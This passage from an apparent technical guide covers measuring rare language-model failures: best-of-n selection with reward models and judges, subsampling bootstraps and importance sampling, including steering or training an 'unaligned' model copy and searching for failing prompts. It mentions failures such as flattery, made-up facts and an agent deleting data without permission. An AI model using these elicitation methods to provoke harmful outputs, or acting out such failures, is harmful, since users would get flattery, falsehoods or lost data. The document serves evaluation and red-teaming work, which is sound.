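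So low overall accuracy is a useful warning sign, and it takes less work to measure. High accuracy still can't guarantee good top-ranked outputs, as the mathematical result shows, but in these data the two went together. The comparison has little power to separate them, since the limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests. With 32 responses per prompt, it also can't measure quality in the top 1% or 0.1%.

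This experiment needed no human labels because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. For an open-ended task with about 500 prompts, people would need to label the top four responses to each prompt and perhaps one random response for comparison, or about 2,500 responses in all. Using only the spread of the proxy scores requires no labels, but it predicted failures worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.355.

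### When wrong answers win

For problems with a right answer, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a contest between two tails. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses follow normal distributions with means m_c and m_w and standard deviations s_c and s_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread, the correct responses win at first and the wrong ones overtake them at about

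n* = exp[(m_c − m_w)²/(2 × (s_w − s_c)²)]

This crossover is very sensitive to the two standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong responses is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. A small error in estimating either standard deviation therefore makes the predicted crossover almost useless.

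To test the theory, Yano and colleagues took 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, each with 10,000 responses, and scored the responses with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct responses had a higher mean score but wrong responses had a wider spread of scores, so the theory predicts that best-of-n should eventually fail. Average accuracy still kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems where adding candidates eventually reduced accuracy, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Average accuracy can improve while selection gets much worse on some prompts, so a team should also look at the curves for separate groups of prompts.

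Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early without any labels. The rule splits the proxy scores for a prompt into two normal distributions, treats the higher one as the scores of correct responses, and stops generating once n passes the estimated crossover. It assumes that correct responses score higher on average, which was true in 89% of cases. With the same reward model, the rule generated 28% fewer responses at the largest n and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. It raised accuracy on the harmed subset only from 4.9% to 8.6%, so most of the damage remained.

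### Judges that score well and choose badly

Selection can also disappoint at a small n, where extreme errors hardly matter. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses. To see whether that was good enough for choosing, Landesberg calculated the recovery rate:

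(judge's choice − random choice)/(best choice − random choice)

with each term an average reference score. The judge recovered only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, when guessing would get about 25%.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge that gives those answers lower scores will look accurate, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. The recovery rate would equal this if scores were normal and had no ties. Ties probably account for some of the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave the same score to both answers in two-thirds of the pairs.

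Adding a deliberately bad response to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the recovery rate to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling good responses apart. Recalibrating five judges' scores without changing the order of the scores improved overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the recovery rate. Neither result is much help in predicting how well a judge will do when all the candidates are plausible.

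Asking the judge to compare responses directly gave mixed results. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a smaller test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. A team should test the judge with the same number and kind of candidates that the judge will choose among in use.

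### Labelling only some of the prompts

Landesberg also tested how many prompts need labels to estimate the recovery rate. The *doubly robust* estimator works much like prediction-powered inference, using the labelled prompts to correct a cheap prediction for every prompt:

V̂ = (1/K) × Σ [m_i + (L_i/π_i) × (R_i − m_i)]

Here K is the number of prompts, m_i is the predicted true score of the chosen response to prompt i, and R_i is that response's actual score. L_i is 1 if the prompt has labels and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the prompt's chance of being labelled. The estimator gets its name because it works if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are right. A team that picks which prompts to label at random knows these probabilities.

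| Prompts labelled | Estimated recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

The estimates stayed within about two percentage points of the full result, and every interval excluded zero, so even the smallest budget was enough to show that the judge does better than chance. Most of this stability comes from having many prompts, since the 10% budget still covers 500 of them, or 2,000 labels if people score all four candidates. The predictions helped only a little. With them, the interval at that budget was about 2.7 times as wide as with full labelling, while labelling a random tenth of the prompts without predictions would make it about 3.2 times as wide.

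Best-of-4 is also an easy case, because about half of the ranking matters. The results don't show that a tenth of the labels would be enough at n = 64 if people labelled random responses instead of likely winners. The "labels" were stored reference scores, so the test didn't measure the effects of errors or disagreements among human raters.

Using the judge's confidence to choose which prompts to label gave a higher variance than choosing them at random. Landesberg gave more labels to prompts where the judge's top two scores were close, on the theory that its choice was least certain there. The variance was 20% higher than with random labelling when a quarter of the prompts were labelled, and twice as high when half were. Allocating labels by the true spread of quality within each prompt, had it been known in advance, would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively. The judge's scores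 predicted that spread poorly, partly because the top score was nearly always tied. Unless a pilot shows that some easily obtained signal predicts where the judge goes wrong, it is safer to choose prompts at random and use the proxy's ranking only to decide which response to each prompt gets the label.

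## Resampling a labelled pool to see what a smaller budget would give

A team with a labelled pool can see what a smaller budget would have given by ignoring some of the labels and recomputing the estimate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* did this with half, a quarter and a tenth of its labelled prompts. This is most useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as an estimate that depends on a fitted calibration curve.

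### The subsample bootstrap

The full procedure repeats this test many times at each budget:

1. Label a random pool of N outputs.
2. Draw a random subset of m of them, and compute the statistic (a tail mean, for example) as if the other labels didn't exist.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and record how much the results vary.
4. Do the same for other values of m, and plot the spread against m.
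5. Choose the smallest m whose spread is within the precision the team wants.

Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, used a version of this resampling to shrink benchmarks. They started with seven models' results on every question. At each subset size, they drew 10,000 subsets and recorded, for each one, the largest gap between any model's subset score and its full score. They stopped adding questions when another step lowered the 95th percentile of these gaps by less than one percentage point. This left 1,500 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 250 of the 541 in IFEval, a test of following instructions. On the final subsets, none of the seven models' scores differed from its full-benchmark score by more than 2.62 points, but the IFEval score of a compressed version of one of these models differed by 8.17 points.

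Their stopping rule depends on the size of the steps, which was 50 questions for IFEval and 500 for MMLU. Smaller steps bring smaller gains, so they can end the search sooner. Setting a target for the spread itself avoids this problem.

Shrinking a benchmark permanently is also risky when failures are rare. If only one MMLU question triggered a harmful answer, a random subset of 1,500 questions would have an 89% chance of leaving it out, and every later test on that subset would then miss the failure.

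### Overlap, missing failures and repeated prompts

The plotted curve can be too optimistic because the subsets overlap. Two random subsets of 1,500 from a pool of 2,000 have about 1,125 outputs in common, so they give similar results. For an average, drawing without replacement gives a variance of

(σ²/m) × (N − m)/(N − 1)

where σ² is the variance within the pool. A fresh sample of m outputs would have a variance of about σ²/m. The extra factor is harmless when m is a twentieth of N, but it halves the variance when m is half of N. At m = N, every subset is the whole pool and the spread is zero, which would wrongly suggest that N labels give a perfect answer. The team can divide the variance by this factor or draw with replacement.

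The factor is appropriate if the team only wants to reproduce the score on the full pool, as Das and colleagues did. If they had wanted to estimate performance on new prompts, their IFEval curve would have understated the spread at 250 questions by about 27%.

Qiu shows that ignoring the limited supply of templates and problems can make a planning estimate too low. When 100 maths problems came from ten templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation measured on held-out questions was 3.52 times as large. From the same pilot data, the textbook design-effect formula predicted 2.77 times, while a prediction that allowed for the limited supply gave 3.49.

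More seriously, resampling can't produce a kind of failure that isn't in the pool. A pool of 1,000 random labels from the running example has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Every subset would then have a failure rate of zero, so the curve would stay at zero, as if one label were enough.

The team also has to resample all of a prompt's runs together. In the running example, it would draw from the 1,000 prompts and keep all 100 runs of each one drawn. Drawing from the 100,000 outputs separately would treat runs of the same prompt as independent and understate the uncertainty. If the planned study will use fewer runs per prompt, each resample should include only that many.

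Resampling whole groups works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests on 100 maths problems, nominal 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates, but 85% of the time when they came from ten. With 40 programming tasks, coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight code repositories, 53% when they came from two, and 0% when they came from one, because every resample of a single repository is identical. Estimating the within-group correlation from other data and widening the ordinary interval to account for it raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in these designs with few groups.

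### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at the extremes

The ordinary bootstrap draws N outputs with replacement from a pool of N, so some outputs appear several times and others not at all. It works well for averages of many similar values, but it can fail badly for a maximum.

The highest score in the pool appears in a resample with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

and whenever it appears, it is the resample's maximum. About 95% of resampled maxima equal one of the pool's top three scores, and none can exceed the highest. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, gives the example of values spread evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit. The true distribution of the sample maximum is smooth, while the bootstrap distribution has a lump of 63% at a single value.

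A larger pool doesn't make resampling more reliable for the maximum. Thousands of outputs each contribute a little to an average, and for that purpose the pool comes to resemble the population closely as it grows. The maximum depends on the few highest scores and the gaps between them. *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, 1997) shows that, on the scale of those gaps, the top of the sample still looks like a handful of random points however large the sample gets.

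Rare failures cause a similar problem. If the pool has no failures, the bootstrap interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero. If it has one failure in 1,000 labels, about 98% of resamples include that failure at most three times, so the interval runs from 0% to about 0.3%. The exact binomial upper limit is about 0.56%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found that bootstrap intervals did poorly on small evaluations.

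### Drawing fewer outputs than the pool holds

The usual way to handle extremes is to draw resamples much smaller than the pool. This is called the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*, where m is the resample size and n is the pool size (N here). Some statisticians use that name only when drawing with replacement, and call the version without replacement *subsampling*.

Horowitz explains that each subset drawn without replacement is a random sample of size m from the original population. The method therefore shows directly how the statistic behaves in samples of that size. The theory requires m to grow without limit as N grows, so that the subsets behave like large samples. It also requires m/N to shrink towards zero, so that the estimate from the full pool varies little compared with the estimates from the subsets.

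Drawing without replacement works under weaker conditions than drawing with replacement. Bickel and colleagues show that drawing with replacement also works if around √m duplicates barely change the statistic. A count of distinct failing prompts could violate this condition, because duplicates use up draws without adding new prompts.

For planning a study with m labels, the spread among subsets of size m is already what the team needs. To get an interval for the estimate from all N labels, the team has to rescale it. Let T(N) be the estimate from the pool and T(m) the estimate from a subset. Let τ(N) be a scaling factor for which τ(N) × [T(N) − truth] settles into a fixed distribution as N grows. The 95% interval runs from

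T(N) − q_high/τ(N) to T(N) − q_low/τ(N)

where q_low and q_high are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of τ(m) × [T(m) − T(N)].

For an average, τ(N) is √N, which is why *Hyperparameter Selection for Subsampling Bootstraps* (2020) multiplies the variance among small resamples by the resample size divided by the pool size. For the maximum of scores spread evenly up to a limit, τ(N) is N. Suppose a pool has 1,000 scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. The highest score in a subset of 100 will be about 0.09 below the pool's highest on average. The pool is ten times the size of the subset, so dividing this gap by ten gives an estimate of how far the pool's highest score is below the limit. The estimate is about 0.009, close to the true average gap of 0.010. Using √N instead would wrongly give 0.028.

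The right factor is harder to find when scores have no sharp limit, because it depends on the shape of the tail. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, an R package for these methods, tested a way of estimating the factor from the data. For the maximum of 500 evenly spread values, the correct power of N is 1, but the average estimate was 0.77 or 1.00, depending on the subset sizes used. They recommend finding the factor another way, such as by simulating from a model.

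Smaller subsets don't solve the problem of rare failures either. If we draw subsets of 100 without replacement from the pool with one failure in 1,000 labels, the failure appears in 10% of them. With the usual √N scaling, the interval for the failure rate runs from −0.18% to 0.13%, so its upper end is even further below the exact limit than the ordinary bootstrap's. The theory assumes that the subset size m grows while the failure rate stays fixed, so that each subset eventually contains many failures. Here, subsets contain an average of 0.1 failures. An exact binomial interval is better for a failure rate.

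### Choosing the subset size

The conditions on m leave a wide choice. With a pool of 1,000, the square root of N gives subsets of 32 and N^(3/4) gives subsets of 178, and both rules satisfy the theory. Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, study a rule that lets the data decide:

1. Try a series of sizes, each a fixed fraction q of the one before. With q = 0.75 and a pool of 1,000, these are 1,000, 750, 563, 422, 317 and so on.
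2. For each size, find the resampled distribution of the scaled statistic.
3. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for each pair of neighbouring sizes.
4. Use the size where this gap is smallest.

The rule assumes that a small change in m should make little difference when m is in the right range. Bickel and Sakov give conditions under which the rule works and apply it to confidence bounds for high percentiles.

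Dalitz and Lögler compared the Bickel–Sakov rule with two other rules in simulations of four statistics, including a maximum. Its coverage approached 95% as the samples grew and was slightly better than the closest alternative's for three of the four statistics. However, the resulting m varied considerably from sample to sample. A rule based on finding the most stable interval endpoints did worse. It always made m proportional to N, which violates the second condition, and its coverage for one statistic was only about 70% even in large samples.

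For an ordinary average, the standard bootstrap was better than smaller resamples, which were competitive only with about 2,000 observations or more and a lucky choice of the resample size, m. Smaller resamples are therefore best kept for statistics that the standard bootstrap handles badly.

### Voting among resampled winners

Best-of-n has the same problem because it also depends on a maximum. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller resamples to choose better answers. The method generates N responses to a question, draws m of them with replacement, and keeps the final answer from the response with the highest reward-model score. It repeats the draw and selection about 10,000 times and returns the answer kept most often.

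This helps because the winner of best-of-n depends partly on luck. For about 175 of 500 maths questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of choosing a correct answer. If the correct answer is the most likely winner, even with a probability of only 40%, a vote over enough independent runs will nearly always find it. Generating new responses for every run would take much more compute, so the method reuses the same N responses.

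The resample size m has to be smaller than the pool size N. If they were equal, the top-scoring response would win at least 63% of the resamples, so the vote would always return the same answer as ordinary best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues chose m with an adaptation of the Bickel–Sakov rule and also tried the square root of N. Both gave accuracy close to the best of any m they tried.

The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. With 128 responses per question, accuracy on a set of 500 competition maths problems rose by 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points. On a commonsense quiz, one combination showed no clear change. The method needs answers that can match each other exactly, so it doesn't suit open-ended text. If the reward model makes a wrong answer the most likely winner, voting picks that answer more consistently.

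It also doesn't measure quality, because the votes aren't labels. The ranking weights used to estimate the true value of best-of-n from a labelled pool already average over every possible subset, so random resampling doesn't improve the point estimate.

### Getting by with few subsamples

Recomputing an average 10,000 times is quick, but refitting a large judge-calibration model 10,000 times may not be practical. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) shows that even one resample can give a valid interval in large samples if the estimate is approximately normal. However, that interval is on average about five times as wide as one from many resamples.

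Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2025), in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*, extend this to subsets drawn without replacement. With B subsets, their interval is

T(N) ± t × √[m/(N − m)] × S

where S is the square root of the average squared difference between T(m) and T(N), and t comes from Student's t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. The square-root factor both rescales from m to N and corrects for overlap. In simulations of a medical risk estimate, five subsets gave coverage of 93% to 96%, with intervals about a quarter wider than the standard ones. With 25 subsets, they were only 4% to 8% wider.

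Duplicates can distort an estimate that uses cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If outputs are drawn with replacement, copies of the same output can land in both parts. In an example from Ohlendorff and colleagues, this made a badly overfitted model appear to beat the true one, with an AUC of 64.8% against 56.9%. Without replacement, the true model was slightly ahead. A team that cross-validates a judge's calibration curve on outputs drawn with replacement could likewise favour an overfitted curve.

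These intervals require an approximately normal estimate, which rules out a maximum. Paul and Kuchibhotla correct a different subsampling interval, which uses ranked results from the subsets and can handle a maximum. The usual version is reliable only with many subsets. Their corrected cutoffs work with as few as 39 subsets for a 95% interval, which then runs between the smallest and largest scaled results. They tested a 90% version on the maximum of 100 evenly spread values, and it reached its stated coverage with 19 subsets. The correction deals only with having too few subsets, and can't make up for a wrong scaling factor or a pool that is too small.

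### A plan from 2,000 labels

Suppose a team labels one output from each of 2,000 prompts on a severity scale from 0 to 10. People give 1,950 outputs a 0, 36 a 1, 12 a 3 and two a 10. The worst 5% is 100 outputs, including all 50 with any harm, so the tail mean is 0.92. Resampling this pilot would give roughly the following curves:

| Labels | Standard deviation of the tail mean, without replacement | Standard deviation of the tail mean, with replacement |
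|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 1,500 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | Not possible | 0.13 |
| 8,000 | Not possible | 0.09 |

For a standard error of 0.2, the team would need about 920 labels according to the uncorrected curve without replacement, or about 1,700 according to the curve with replacement. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 6,800 labels, more than three times the size of the pilot.

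That last figure is very uncertain because the two outputs with a score of 10 account for 58% of the variance. With two such outputs in 2,000, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. If the other scores are as common as in the pilot, the number of labels needed could be from 3,300 to 17,000 across that interval. If the true rate is 0.1%, about one pilot in seven would contain no 10s. A team with such a pilot would plan for about 2,800 labels and probably miss its target.

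How far a team can extrapolate from a pilot therefore depends more on the number of severe outputs in it than on its total size. If all failures are equally severe, the relative error in the planned number of labels is about 22% with 20 failures and 71% with two, roughly the same as for the estimated failure rate. A team that has found dozens of failures can reasonably plan a study several times larger than the pilot. If it has found only two, it should treat 6,800 as a rough guide, label another few thousand outputs and redo the calculation.

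Even then, the plan covers only the kinds of harm that appeared in the pilot. Suppose the scale went up to 100 and nobody had found an output that bad. By the rule of three, such outputs could still make up 0.15% of the total, which would add 3 points to a tail mean of 0.92. High percentiles have the same limit. There is a 14% chance that all 2,000 outputs fall below the 99.9th percentile, in which case resampling them can't show what lies above it. Estimating that region takes more labels or an assumption about the shape of the tail, as in extreme-value methods.

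## Drawing failures more often and reweighting them

Resampling can't produce a failure that the pool doesn't contain. A team that controls how outputs are generated can instead use *importance sampling*, which means drawing outputs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, labeling them, and then correcting for the alteration. The altered distribution is called the *proposal*, and it can be a modified copy of the model or a different mix of prompts.

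The correction works like the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator for judge-guided labels, which gives more weight to failures that had a smaller chance of selection. Here, though, the team generates new outputs rather than choosing among existing ones, so it may need only hundreds of outputs instead of a million.

### How the weights correct the estimate

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, q(y) the probability that the proposal produces it, and F(y) the verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

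P = Σ p(y) × F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × F(y)

with both sums taken over all possible outputs. The second sum is an average over the proposal's outputs, so a team can estimate it from n draws:

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ w_i × F_i, where w_i = p(y_i)/q(y_i)

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

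The best possible proposal is

q*(y) = p(y) × F(y)/P

Every draw from the ideal proposal would be a failure with weight P, the failure probability, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P, but it shows that a good proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If a share r of the proposal's outputs are failures, then

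Var(P̂) = (P²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + U/r]

The first part is large when the proposal rarely draws failures. The second is large when the failures' weights are uneven, since U is the variance of those weights divided by the square of their mean.

Suppose P is 0.0001, 20% of draws from the proposal are failures, and all failures have equal weights. Then U is zero and the bracket equals 4, so 500 draws give a relative standard error of √(4/500), or about 9%. People would find about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0005. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million labels for the same precision.

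### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Now suppose failures come in two equally likely forms, such as a blunt harmful answer and one disguised as a story. The proposal still fails 20% of the time, but almost always in the blunt form. It produces the disguised form once in 100,000 draws.

With 500 draws, the disguised form has a 99.5% chance of never appearing. The team then finds about 100 blunt failures, each with a weight of 0.00025, and estimates P at about 0.00005, half the true value. The relative standard error calculated from these draws is only 9%. In the other 0.5% of studies, one disguised failure appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate rises to about 0.01, 100 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased because these two outcomes average out to the true value, but almost no single study gets close to it. Its true relative standard error is about 700%, compared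 with 450% for 500 direct samples.

The usual diagnostic doesn't reveal the problem. The effective sample size among the failures is

(Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²

where the sums run over the failures found. It equals 100 when all 100 weights are the same, so the flawed proposal looks perfect. If a disguised failure does appear, the effective sample size falls to about 1, but by then the team already has an absurd estimate. Yang and colleagues make the general point that unseen forms of failure can make U arbitrarily large while the observed weights look even.

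A theoretical rule for the number of draws can mislead here as well. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting the number needed is about

e^K

where K is the KL divergence from the original model's failures to the proposal. To calculate it, divide each failure's weight by P and average the logarithm of the result over the failures that the original model would produce. For direct sampling, the rule gives 1/P, or 10,000 draws. For the good proposal it gives 5, which is enough to expect one failure.

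The rule gives about 350 draws for the flawed proposal, yet 500 draws nearly always miss half the failure probability. The full theorem requires a margin for how much the logarithms vary, and here they vary enormously. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that avoids this problem. The weight of a typical failure from the original model, divided by P, must almost always be tiny compared with n. This ratio is 2.5 for a blunt failure and 50,000 for a disguised one, so the team needs far more than 50,000 draws.

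The team could also have seen the danger by calculating the variance, if they had known the true weights. But *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that rare, very large weights dominate the variance, and that a small sample is likely to miss them.

One check is to collect failures from elsewhere, such as an older model or a red team (people who try to make the model misbehave), and calculate what weight each would have had. A disguised failure would stand out because its weight would be 20,000 times that of a blunt one. This needs no new labels, but it only catches known kinds of failure. Another check is to build a second proposal in a different way and see whether the two estimates agree.

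### Why long outputs make the weights unstable

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an output is a product:

w = [p(first token)/q(first token)] × [p(second token)/q(second token)] × …

where each probability depends on the tokens already written. Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically differ by about 10% on a token, and the steps are independent. After L tokens the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.01 × L. If it follows a bell curve, the effective sample size is a share e^(−0.01 × L) of the number of failures. That is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000, so even thousands of failures would be worth less than one equally weighted failure.

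A proposal for long answers therefore has to stay very close to the original model at most steps or differ from it at only a few. This is harder for AI agents, whose records of actions and results can run to many thousands of tokens.

### Four designs

Researchers have built proposals for language models in several ways. Wu and Hilton changed the prompts, while Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the model that answers it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers and names in maths questions.

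| Study | Access needed | Source of the reference values | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Model weights and the exact distribution of prompts | 4.3 billion random prompts | Exact token match |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10,000 direct runs per prompt | Language-model graders |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights, and the ability to train a copy | 512,000 or 1,024,000 ordinary runs | Exact token match, or a simple profanity classifier |
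| Kim and colleagues | Only the ability to choose inputs and read answers | Stored answers to about 100,000 versions of each question | Exact numerical answer |

### Searching for failing prompts

Wu and Hilton studied transformers (the standard type of language model) with one, two or four layers, which were tiny even in 2024. They defined eight prompt distributions, including English words, Python code and strings of hexadecimal characters, and drew each token of a prompt independently. For each distribution and model, they chose up to 256 target tokens, each of which the model would output for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion prompts. Direct sampling with about 65,000 model calls per estimate would rarely find even one prompt that produced the target token.

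Their simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the current proposal.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the model's score for the target.
3. Make the helpful tokens more likely in the next round.
4. Average the weighted estimates from all the rounds.

This method treats positions separately, so it can't account for tokens that matter only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can, because it takes a random walk through whole prompts. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that the walk visits prompts where the target scores highly more often. The weights then correct for this oversampling.

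The researchers scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate. The table gives the average over the eight distributions. A constant guess stands in for direct sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
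| Better of two methods based on activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. Its random-walk version took the lead as models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or 11 times too high.

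These scores also benefit from information that a real study wouldn't have. The methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

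Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the team can calculate how likely the method was to choose each prompt. But importance sampling fails wherever the search for prompts fails. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that produces a particular code, although the code's probability is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. That was one reason they also tried estimating probabilities from the model's activations.

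### Sampling from a steered model

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations during generation. A stronger shift produces more failures but also takes the altered model further from the original, so they use two techniques to keep the weights under control. They blend the two models' probabilities for each token, and after a certain number of tokens they switch back to the original model, which makes every later token's ratio exactly 1.

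They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, which searches for the proposal closest to the ideal q*. It draws outputs using many random settings, weights the failures among them, and picks the settings that would have made those weighted failures most likely. They ran this search on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests and used the resulting proposal for all of them. In tests on five models, that proposal had a lower error than proposals with other shift strengths.

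With 500 to 1,000 draws per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct runs, which is the basis for the reported 10- to 20-fold reduction in draws. The method also found more prompts with a nonzero failure probability in 500 draws than direct sampling did in 1,000. The researchers also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to ordinary but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

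The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If a prompt's true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 direct runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures. The researchers left out prompts whose reference value was zero, so for prompts at this rate, the remaining reference values would be about 58% too high on average. A reference this noisy can't confirm a precise estimate, and it would also hide any saving much larger than 20-fold.

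Some of the estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a failure probability of 5 in a trillion. That may be right, but the estimate would also be very low if the proposal distribution missed the model's usual way of failing on that request.

### Training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the bad behaviour, which may not exist if the failure is rare enough. *Iterative Unalignment*, the method from Yang and colleagues, starts without any. It trains a copy of the model to score highly on a *surrogate*, a smooth measure that rises as a failure becomes more likely. If the failure is an agent deleting important data without permission, the surrogate could measure how likely the agent is to issue any delete command. Many high-scoring outputs won't be failures, which wastes draws but does no other harm. A surrogate that doesn't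 rise for some kinds of failure is worse, because the trained copy may hardly ever produce them.

Training also penalises the copy for moving its token probabilities away from the original's. The penalty grows when the weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are even enough. After training, the researchers freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and calculate the weighted estimate from them.

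They tested this on 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2B. Most of the events were harmless, such as a given word appearing in a 50-token continuation. For these, the researchers could get an unusually good reference value by sampling ordinary outputs and adding up the probability the model gave the word at each step until it first appeared. Every run contributes to this estimate, even if the word never appears. With a million runs, they measured a probability of 4 in a billion with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting occurrences would take about 100 billion runs to reach a relative standard error of 10% for a one-in-a-billion event.

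They compared methods by the number of draws each needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 draws at a length of 50 tokens, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even including the computation used for training, the trained proposal reduced total computation more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy they plotted. The number of draws also stayed manageable as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, though 50 tokens is much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

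The savings were smaller when an event needed several words, and training cost more than it saved when the event was fairly common. These results are for ten-token outputs from GPT-2:

| Event | Probability | Direct draws | Draws after training | Direct sampling's computing cost, as a multiple of the method's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| Three words in order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
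| Three words in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

The closest test to a safety evaluation used a classifier that scored text for profanity. On GPT-2, about 1 in 12,000 ten-token outputs exceeded its strictest threshold. The trained proposal needed 64 draws, compared with about 35,000 for direct sampling. By the researchers' timings, however, direct sampling would have taken 160 seconds and the trained proposal 213, with nearly all of the 213 spent on training.

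For real failures, which lack the token shortcut, a team has no comparable reference and may have trouble finding a surrogate that covers every form of the failure. In a preliminary test, errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without training a proposal, and shift effort towards partly written outputs that look more likely to fail.

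### Learning which inputs cause errors

Kim and colleagues' method doesn't require access to the model's internals. They took nine school-level maths questions and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. To filter out random errors, they had the model answer each version several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong.

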